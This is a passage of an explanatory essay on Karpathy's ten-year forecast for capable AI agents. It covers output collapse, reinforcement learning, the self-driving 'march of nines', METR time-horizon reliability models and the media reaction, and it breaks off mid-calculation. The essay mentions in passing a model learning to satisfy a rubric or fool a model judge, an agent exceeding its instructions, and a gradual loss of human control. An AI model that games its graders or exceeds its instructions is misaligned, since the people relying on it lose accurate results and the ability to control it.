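Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured output collapse on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

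Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for iPhone cases. Developers therefore can't count on getting much more variety by mixing several models' reflections on the same chapter.

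These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing what two truly different answers would score. Jiang and colleagues mentioned that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two texts about the same subject will score higher. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues looked for a fairer comparison in the original answers. Rylan Schaeffer had also worked on the children's-story experiment.

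They compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models seem to repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request in the same style.

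Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river, compared with 90.2% of the older models' answers. This repetition resembles Karpathy's three jokes, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often a group of people would do so today. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them.

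When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. So a better prompt can make a model's answers less predictable, but this is weak evidence that the model has many more ideas. A chapter may also offer more to write about than a metaphor does.

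### Reinforcement learning since the interview

In this part of the conversation with Patel, Karpathy estimated that language models need one major update to the way they learn, and then three to five more. He expected the first to involve reviewing and reflecting on solutions, and mentioned a Google paper on this idea that he had seen the day before. He said he had read only the abstracts of such papers. None had yet convinced him that the idea works at the scale of a leading laboratory, although the laboratories might have made progress in private.

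Karpathy never listed the other updates, so nobody can check whether they have been made. But researchers have been working on several ways for models to learn more from each attempt.

The most direct method is on-policy distillation, of which Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation is one version. The teacher gives its probabilities for every token the student writes, so a 1,000-token attempt yields 1,000 corrections, while an ordinary grade yields less than one bit. But the method needs a teacher that knows more than the student, which is easy to provide for small models and hard for the best model in the world.

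Rubric rewards extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no single correct answer. A rubric for replying to a customer's complaint might include whether the reply apologises, offers the right refund and avoids promises that the bakery can't keep. Judging these three points separately gives the model more information than one overall mark, and probably makes the judge harder to fool with nonsense. But the judge is usually a language model, so Karpathy's warning about long training also applies. A model could also learn to satisfy every item in the rubric and still write replies that annoy people.

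In self-play, a model supplies its own opponents or problems. This worked for AlphaZero because the rules of Go determine who has won. A programming model can likewise set itself problems and run the code to check its answers. But output collapse may cause trouble again, because a model that produces only three jokes may also produce only a few kinds of problem.

Learning from reflection, Karpathy's favourite, has the weakest support so far. According to the survey of earlier work in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, models that revise their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds. They often fail to correct an error even when shown where it is, and a mistaken reflection can strengthen a false belief. Most of this evidence is about revising an answer rather than training on the revision, but a model that can't tell which parts of its work were good won't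 write useful training examples about it.

Meanwhile, the laboratories made much progress with reinforcement learning, the method Karpathy had called terrible. In his December 2025 year-end review, Karpathy wrote that they had previously trained models in three stages: pre-training, imitation of good answers, and reinforcement learning based on people's preferences. During 2025 they added a long stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks on tasks such as maths and programming puzzles. These rewards are much harder to cheat than a model judge, so the training can continue for far longer.

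Willison dates the start of this approach to September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. He quotes Karpathy's explanation that models trained this way spontaneously develop strategies that resemble reasoning. Karpathy thought the approach was good value for money and attributed most of the year's progress to longer training runs with it.

The strategies partly address Karpathy's complaint that models don't review their work. A reasoning model often backtracks after a mistake halfway through an attempt, and it learned to do so only from grades on final answers. But this review happens only during the attempt. Training afterwards still gives the mistake and its correction the same weight.

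This record may be evidence that Karpathy overestimated the need for new algorithms. A wasteful method may be good enough when computing power is plentiful and errors cancel over millions of attempts. By his own account, the laboratories got most of a year's progress by running a known method for longer, and he didn't say that the method had reached its limit. GPT-6 Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 may be another example, although one can't tell from test scores how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

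The same record also fits his view. Progress was fastest in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer and grading only the final result works best. The record doesn't show that the method can teach an agent which complaints are serious, since nobody has a set of correct answers to grade against. Part of the progress may also have been a one-time gain from spending heavily on a stage of training that laboratories had barely used before.

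The first reading seems right for programming, where Karpathy already looks too pessimistic in saying that several new algorithms are needed. The second is more convincing so far for the rest of an intern's work. But developers can extend verifiable rewards to other jobs by building tests and realistic practice tasks, such as a simulated shop with simulated customers. This doesn't require a new algorithm, but it does require a lot of work for each kind of job and could easily take years.

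## Self-driving cars and the cost of reliability

Karpathy had already done this kind of slow work on self-driving at Tesla, where engineers deal with one situation after another. He told Patel that many of his intuitions about AI come from that work.

Self-driving had impressive demonstrations early on. Karpathy mentioned a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. About a dozen people started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and around 2014 a friend who worked on it took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly. Karpathy calls it a Waymo, although the project only took that name in 2016, as Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told the investment firm a16z in an interview. After the ride, Karpathy thought self-driving was very close. More than ten years later, he told Patel that it was "not even near done".

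One perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability. A car that makes a serious mistake on one ride in ten will still give a visitor a perfect ride 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that a car fails on fewer than one ride in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 rides in a row without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Karpathy says he is now extremely unimpressed by demos, especially ones prepared just to show him. He finds it a bit better if he can try the system himself.

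### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work between a demo and a product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third. In his experience, every nine takes the same amount of work. If w is the work needed for one nine, the failure rate after an amount of work W is

e = 10^(−W/w)

Failures therefore fall exponentially as the work continues, but each nine brings less visible improvement than the one before. Going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 90 failures in every 1,000 attempts. The same amount of work then prevents nine more, and after that fewer than one. A company that stops when the improvements become hard to notice may stop several nines too early for a job like driving.

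The march of nines can give a date only with an estimate of how long each nine takes. Karpathy said Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, though he didn't know the exact number. That is 20 to 30 months per nine. At that rate, an agent that works 90% of the time would reach 99.9% in about three to five years, and a decade would add four to six nines from that starting point. Few employers would require 99.9999% reliability from an intern. The march of nines on its own therefore suggests less than ten years for most office work, unless nines come more slowly for agents than they did at Tesla. Karpathy had other reasons for forecasting a decade, including agents' lack of memory and the new learning methods he thought they would need.

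Each additional nine of reliability matters more on long tasks. If an agent has to get 100 steps right and each one succeeds 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time.

This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the whole task, but agents can often notice a mistake and fix it. When the bakery's agent breaks the basket code, the two-loaf test fails and the agent tries again, which a car can't do after it has hit something. If the agent fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9% without a better model.

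### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how agents cope with longer work. The group has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled people to complete many of them against the clock. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR describes the model's success rate on a task that takes a person time t with the curve

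p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model behind the original ChatGPT had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and that GPT-4's was four minutes in 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes at the end of 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

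The growth surprised even METR staff. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls that in January she expected the longest horizon at year's end to be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached half that within weeks, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

METR's first paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, but later estimates are faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a revised set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of the computing budget that companies can no longer scale it up as quickly. A doubling time of four months is reasonable for the recent pace, and seven months for a slower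 one.

### From succeeding half the time to almost always

Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the key problem with generative AI, and that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address it.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a way to get from the 50% horizon to stricter ones. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h:

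p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This answers a question that had puzzled Ord, which is why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't simply do a 16-hour one by working for two days. The horizon for any other success rate p is

h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32h, where h is the 50% horizon, or about a third as long. The 99% horizon is 0.0145h, or one sixty-ninth as long. A model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes.

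Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, and it takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings to restore it. A nine therefore takes about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 23 months if it doubles every seven. The longer figure is within the range of Karpathy's experience at Tesla, but this may be a coincidence, since Tesla improved one system for one job while METR compares successive general models.

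Ord's model fitted fairly well when he proposed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, within the margin of error. The fit was worse for later AI systems. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, while METR's figures imply about 70 minutes.

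Gus Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, which medical researchers use to study survival:

p = e^(−(λt)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall failure rate and κ describes how it changes during the task. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model and for people, with about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. People who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes apparently seldom fail later, while models keep making mistakes. Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but κ hardly changed between generations.

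This convinced Ord to give up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He puts κ at about 0.6 for most agents. Compared with a constant rate, a falling rate predicts more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, because more of the failures happen near the start. The table compares the two models for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
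|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 min | 0.8 seconds |

The 0.8-second figure is unreliable because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the measured results about equally well, yet Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's. Hamilton calculates that it could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to distinguish the curves at very high success rates, and METR has about 230. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon because the tasks would have to be very short and a few broken ones could change the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the ones it can measure.

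### Why short tasks still go wrong

The weak results at 80% may partly come from the way METR fits its curve. The fit assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, but models sometimes do. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR (2026) tested the effect in March by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although its record had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The ratio between the two horizons is then much closer to what Ord's constant rate implies. But the failures were real, and they would matter to an owner who hands an agent dozens of small jobs a day.

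In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time people need. He found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes. If that is right, giving an agent shorter tasks won't raise its success rate much until the tasks are very short.

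His result also makes growth in METR's time horizons harder to interpret. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easy region, while nearly all the progress since then has been outside it. The recent growth is therefore more impressive than it looks on the chart.

The failures are also less random than a constant rate suggests. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As Ord pointed out in his original paper, mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate in the combined data even if the rate is constant within each task.

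If agents failed at random, the bakery's owner would have to check everything. If an agent always gets some jobs right and always gets others wrong, she can find out which are which and give it only the jobs it gets right. The agent would then be far more reliable in use than its average score suggests, though it would do less of the work. She would still need many trials to be sure of 99% reliability, and a job that looks like one the agent has always done well can contain something new.

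### When agents might reach each nine

The table uses these models to estimate roughly when an agent would succeed at tasks that take a person eight hours, if the doublings continue. It starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026.

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, constant failure rate | late 2027 | spring 2029 |
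| 99.9%, constant failure rate | early 2029 | spring 2031 |
| 99%, falling failure rate | spring 2029 | autumn 2031 |
| 99.9%, falling failure rate | early 2031 | end of 2034 |

Only the most pessimistic combination comes close to Karpathy's decade. For 80% reliability, starting from METR's own figure of about 70 minutes gives a date between early and autumn 2027.

Even 99% is probably too strict for the intern standard. In METR's original data, as Ord reads them, people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and a little over 20% of the time on the longest ones. They were skilled professionals, but they lacked context for each task and were told to work as fast as possible, so an employee who knows the business would do better. Still, an intern who got 99 out of 100 day-long assignments right would be remarkable. Employers cope with unreliable interns by checking their work and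 explaining their mistakes, but the explanations only help if the intern remembers them.

The starting point is very uncertain, but the dates depend much more on the doubling time. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours, every date comes one doubling later, or four to seven months. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about five hours to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Without the publicly available tasks, its horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

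The timings of human workers add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time could change, but this possible bias remains untested.

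### From test tasks to real work

A more serious doubt is whether horizons on METR's tasks carry over to real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin considers the tasks contrived and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few are "punishing". The last difference matters most for the comparison with cars, because driving is hard mainly because a single mistake can have serious consequences. An agent could do well on tasks that tolerate mistakes and still be far from the nines of reliability that a job like driving requires.

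*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, reports data from inside OpenAI on the length of real work tasks on which its agents succeeded 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and companies may give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve. But the data measure reliability on real work, and they favour the later dates in the table or even later ones.

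*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November 2026, addresses some of these limits. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Karpathy's march of nines starts at 90% reliability, and an agent whose ideas are never good enough hasn't reached that point.

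### Are agents like cars?

Patel thought agents might spread much faster than self-driving cars, partly because most office mistakes don't kill anyone. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and a coding agent that had to match that rate would be much harder to release.

Karpathy accepted that mistakes in many jobs, and in a lot of vibe coding, are less serious than mistakes in driving. But he thought mistakes in serious software could be just as bad. A security hole could leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm from software "almost unbounded". Agents also write code constantly, so one might do seven years' worth of human work in very little time. He is right about the worst cases, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can add to them. But most work includes both minor and serious risks. If the bakery's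 agent refunds the wrong order, the owner loses $20 and can apologise, but she can't undo the damage if it publishes her customers' card details. She can let the agent handle refunds alone and require her approval for anything else that touches the payment system, whereas a driver may face a dangerous decision at any moment.

Patel also suggested that much of the decade spent on self-driving had gone into basic perception and common sense. Developers had to teach cars to interpret a person waving at traffic, for example, whereas today's models already have this kind of ability from pre-training. He thought deploying an agent in a new job might therefore be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced. He agreed that language models have a more general intelligence, and that building a special-purpose system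 may be harder in some ways. But he said the models were still quite fallible and had many gaps, and he didn't know how much ability developers were getting without extra work.

Karpathy conceded most on cost. Patel pointed out that every additional robotaxi requires a whole car, while another copy of an agent needs only computing power. Karpathy replied that bits are "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and that one would expect industry to adopt them much faster. He also thought Patel was roughly right that a car needs a small, fast model because it must react immediately, whereas an agent can usually respond more slowly. He added that serving agents to huge numbers of people would also impose speed constraints.

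These concessions are more about how quickly working agents would spread than about how long it takes to make them work. But the two are related, because a company that can give an agent to a million customers in a week will also discover its rare failures quickly, while a car company has to drive many miles to find them.

When Karpathy gave the interview, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In the spring of 2025 it had reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Tesla had started a much smaller service in Austin that June, with an employee in the passenger seat. Karpathy said he loved Waymo and took it all the time, but he thought it had few cars and was losing money on them. He expected Tesla's approach, which uses fewer sensors, to scale better, though he was not a neutral judge because he had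 worked there.

He also suspected that more people were involved than passengers realise. Waymo has staff at remote centres who can help a car in situations it can't handle. "We haven't actually removed the person," Karpathy said, adding that the companies had moved them out of sight. He admitted that he was guessing about how Waymo's system works. Waymo says that its remote staff answer questions from the car and that the car keeps control of the driving. If so, one person can probably help many cars, and the service still saves a lot of labour.

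By Karpathy's standard, self-driving is finished when people no longer need a driving licence, and he was clearly right that this had taken far longer than his 2014 ride suggested. But unfinished technology can still do a lot of useful work. Waymo reached a quarter of a million rides a week by keeping its cars to places where they drive well. An employer can likewise give an agent only the jobs it has shown it can do. The history of self-driving is therefore a better argument against agents replacing whole employees soon than against their taking over large parts of the work.

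Karpathy expected some delays to come from outside the technology. Driverless cars raised legal and insurance questions, and some people who disliked them found they could stop a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it. He asked what the equivalent of the cone would be for an agent. In an office, it might be a manager who insists on approving every email, however reliable the agent is.

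## Why ten years was heard as bearish

Much of the commentary in the week after Karpathy's forecast treated it as bad news for the AI industry, though ten years for capable agents would be quick by the standard of self-driving. A Carnegie Mellon truck drove itself in 1986, and 39 years later Karpathy still didn't think self-driving was finished.

### Headlines about a bubble

Patel released the episode on a Friday, and Fortune published articles about it the following Monday and Tuesday. The first, *As workers fear for AI job cuts, Open AI co-founder says AI* (Coacci, 2025), presented the forecast as relief for employees worried that agents would take their jobs. In the second, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) asked whether investors had paid far too much for AI companies. She quoted Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a prediction-market aggregator and had written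 on X that if this interview didn't pop the bubble, nothing would.

Roytburg also quoted John Coogan, a host of the technology show TBPN, as writing that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". A few weeks earlier, Richard Sutton had called language models a dead end. In the full post, which Zvi reproduces, Coogan is less alarmed than the quotation suggests. He opens by joking that AI is fake, that even the steam engine is overrated, and that investors should move their money into food, water, shelter and guns, then says that things obviously aren't that bad. TBPN Digest's *Karpathy says AGI is a decade away* (2025), an automated summary of the show, nonetheless lists the advice about food and guns as an example of panic on X.

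Several outlets repeated the word "slop" but applied it to different things. In Zvi's account of the conversation, Karpathy was talking about vibe coding and an industry that pretended its results were amazing. The Economic Times' *AGI is still a decade away, today’s AI agents are slop* (2025) applied the word to agents in general. A summary of the AI Daily Brief podcast, *Why an AGI Delay Doesn't Mean an AI Bubble* (2025), applied it to much of what the industry produces. People who saw only the headlines got a harsher verdict than Karpathy had given.

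Karpathy hadn't predicted a crash either. He told Patel he didn't know whether companies were overbuilding data centres, and Understanding AI quotes him as expecting that "we're going to be able to gobble up what is being built". Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away*, were more careful than Fortune. They called his comments a bucket of cold water for the industry, but noted that he had neither attacked the spending on data centres nor warned of a bubble.

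The mood was already poor before Karpathy spoke. According to the AI Daily Brief summary, a market index had moved from "greed" to "fear", and analysts were comparing the situation to a massive dot-com bust. Around the same weekend, an OpenAI vice-president claimed that GPT-5 had solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom publicly corrected him. The podcast's host thought Karpathy's remarks had such an effect partly because he seemed to have no financial reason to exaggerate, which would have made him a credible source for people who were already nervous.

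### What share prices did

Monday 20 October was the first day investors could trade on the news. TBPN Digest reports that Amazon's shares rose 1.3% that day and Oracle's fell by nearly 5%. Zvi puts Amazon's rise at 1.6% and finds it odd because Amazon's cloud service had an outage. He also quotes Danielle Fong, who wrote that Nvidia was "barely sweating" and that "narrative bubbles pop more easily than market bubbles".

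Oracle had more at stake than most, since it had committed to roughly $300 billion of infrastructure over five years, largely for OpenAI. But the digest doesn't explain the fall, and a one-day 5% move in one stock is weak evidence. If the podcast had convinced investors that AI spending wouldn't pay off, shares in Nvidia, which sells the chips, should have fallen sharply.

### "5-10X pessimistic"

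In a follow-up post on X, Karpathy called his timelines "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what people hear at AI house parties in San Francisco or read in their feeds. He added that they were "still quite optimistic" compared with those of a growing number of AI deniers and sceptics.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) dates Karpathy's clarifying post to 18 October, while *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, a serialized account of Karpathy on a site for programmers, dates it to 21 October. The earlier date is more likely because the AI Daily Brief summary, time-stamped 7:43 a.m. on the 21st, already describes AGI as "5 to 10 times further out" than the hype. If Karpathy posted on the 18th, he had clarified his position before either Fortune story appeared, so the lack of a clarification can't explain the headlines.

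Ten years divided by five or ten is two years or one, so the people at these parties must have expected AGI in late 2026 or 2027. Zvi thought the parties must be crazy. The people he followed mostly expected it in four to ten years, which makes Karpathy's estimate at most two and a half times as long as theirs.

Roytburg paraphrased Karpathy as comparing his forecast with "many public predictions". The comparison is accurate for some of the predictions in her article. Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. It doesn't fit Altman's prediction that AI would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, because Karpathy's ten years is only about twice as long. Karpathy was probably exaggerating a little about the parties too, but some of the most prominent people in the industry were giving dates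 one or two years away.

### Sceptics who claimed him

Karpathy wanted to distance himself from the sceptics, but they had good reason to welcome the interview. *Game over. AGI is not imminent, and LLMs are not the royal* (Marcus, 2025), published on 18 October, listed it among the events that had ended hopes of reaching AGI soon with language models. The other events included an Apple paper on the limits of reasoning models, GPT-5's late and disappointing release, and Sutton's agreement with Marcus's criticisms. Marcus concluded that anyone who thinks the current approach is close to AGI is delusional.

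Marcus was right that Karpathy expected both working agents and AGI much later than the industry did. But Marcus has argued since at least 2020 for a different strategy, whereas Karpathy expected researchers to fix the existing one and told Patel that the problems were surmountable. Weber and Renbarger also distinguished Karpathy from Marcus and the writer Ed Zitron, because both think generative AI's limits will cap its progress. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, noticed Karpathy's frustration with both extremes and placed himself in the middle as well.

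Some readers took "a decade" as a polite way of saying that nobody knows. One of Marcus's commenters read it as an admission that companies can't define AGI, build it or say when it will arrive, but would like people to keep sending money. Coogan remarked that people always say "a decade" about big technologies, such as space travel and nuclear fusion. The suspicion is reasonable because Karpathy had offered no calculation. But he did name specific problems that researchers would have to solve, which he wouldn't have needed to do if he were only being polite.

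Coogan thought long-time doubters such as Yann LeCun and the economist Tyler Cowen now looked great. Zvi objected that a forecaster looks good when events match the forecast, not when someone else makes a similar prediction, and nothing had happened to AI itself that weekend.

### Replies from people who expected it sooner

Zvi had called ten years an eternity for agents, but he objected more to the conclusions people draw from a longer timeline. He described a world-weary realist who says that AGI will take ten years rather than two and will arrive gradually, held back by physical bottlenecks and slow adoption. Zvi was willing to accept all of that, but not the realist's conclusions that growth will barely change, that most people's lives will stay normal and that nobody needs to worry about losing control. He argued that a slow, continuous transition ends in the same place as a fast one,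 and that the delay only gives people some time, which they might use well or badly.

He didn't attribute the whole story to Karpathy, who had told Patel that a gradual loss of control was the most likely outcome. It bothered him that Karpathy could expect this and still sound calm. He had noticed the same habit in Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who says that AGI is far away but, when pressed, turns out to mean about ten years.

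Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the position against hype. He thought a ten-year timeline would still be alarming, and that it might not leave enough time to prepare.

Miles may be right, but ten years is much better than two for preparing. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. Ord lists other work that takes several years to produce results, such as training researchers and building organisations. Zvi is right that a later date doesn't make the outcome safe, but he says little about how much more people could do with the extra time.

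Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, wanted people to accept both that current AI products are slop marketed with nonsense and that a staggering transformation, possibly including human extinction, is 5 to 20 years away and calls for major policy action now. He complained that the public debate had become a quarrel between people who expect AI to take all the jobs in two years and people who call them idiots because they think it will need 10 to 20. Zvi agreed about the transformation but only partly about the slop, because he thought the models were already extremely helpful to those who used them.

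Wildeford's two claims are compatible, because the faults of a product in 2025 are weak evidence about its successors in 2035. Karpathy's ten-year forecast also falls well inside Wildeford's range, so they disagreed very little about dates. Wildeford mostly objected to people who heard "ten years" and felt they could stop thinking about the subject.

Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch had worked on the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, and his company had predicted that superhuman AI programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the scenario's co-authors expected. Schwarz thought Karpathy's technical case against short timelines was better than his own company's, at least for experts. His reply therefore added a commercial reason for delay. In the scenario, a leading laboratory runs huge numbers of expensive agents to speed up its own research, which means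 giving up much of what it could earn by selling that computing power to customers.

He then looked at what the companies had done since April. Anthropic was using Claude Code heavily for its own work. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its video app Sora, although it had also built Codex. Google's priorities hadn't changed much, and he thought Meta and xAI were mostly building entertainment. He concluded that Anthropic was the company most likely to follow the scenario, and he expected it to slow down if the risks grew.

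Schwarz called this light evidence. A company can both use a model in its own research and sell it, and its priorities can change within months. Schwarz's own argument did not fully persuade him either. He liked Karpathy's middle position, but said his personal estimate was closer to the San Francisco parties' than to Karpathy's or his own company's.

### The AI 2027 authors and the laboratories

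Schwarz also collected estimates that other people involved in *AI 2027* had given between June and August, before Karpathy's interview. In August Daniel Kokotajlo said his median had moved from 2028 to 2029, partly because progress had been slightly slower than he expected. Eli Lifland's median was roughly 2032, with a 15–20% chance of AGI by 2027. Nikola Jurkovic had lengthened his estimate from about three years to about four for AI that could automate more than 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2022. Kokotajlo and Jurkovic had thus both moved towards Karpathy's date, but their revisions drew far less attention than his interview.

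Three days after the interview, TBPN Digest reported that no major laboratory had publicly pushed back. It suggested that the laboratories either agreed or didn't want to draw more attention to a bearish message. Their silence is weak evidence for either explanation, because companies seldom respond to podcasts. Zvi does quote an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, but roon's comment was about economic growth, which he said had historically been faster than exponential, and didn't address the ten-year forecast.

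### What ten years was longer than

The table compares Karpathy's forecast with others available that autumn. Besides the forecasts described above, it includes the medians of Patel and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, both as Ord reports them. The June 2033 date comes from a November 2025 copy of a question on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

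| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Years from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AGI | 2025 or 2026 | about 1 at most |
| Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | 1 to 2 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI, definition unclear | 2029 | 3 to 4 |
| Jurkovic | Automates over 95% of 2022's remote jobs | about 2029 | nearly 4 |
| Altman | Surpasses any human in any specialty | by 2030 | 4 to 5 |
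| Lifland | AGI | about 2032 | 6 to 7 |
| Patel | Learns on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work | 2032 | 6 to 7 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | June 2033 | nearly 8 |
| Karpathy | Capable agents, and AGI | about 2035 | 10 |
| Erdil | Automates all remote work | 2045 | 19 to 20 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 21 to 22 |

The forecasts are for different milestones, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Karpathy's date is later than those of all three company leaders, but only about two years later than Metaculus's and three years later than that of Patel, who treated the forecast as needing explanation when he interviewed him. It is also a decade earlier than Erdil's date and 12 years earlier than the surveyed researchers'. The researchers' estimate was two years old when Karpathy made his forecast. Ord notes that their timelines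 had shortened by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a new survey might well have given an earlier date.

A single number also hides how much forecasts overlap. Karpathy gave no range, but suppose he meant that there was an even chance of AGI within ten years and that the chance was the same every year. The probability of it arriving within t years is then

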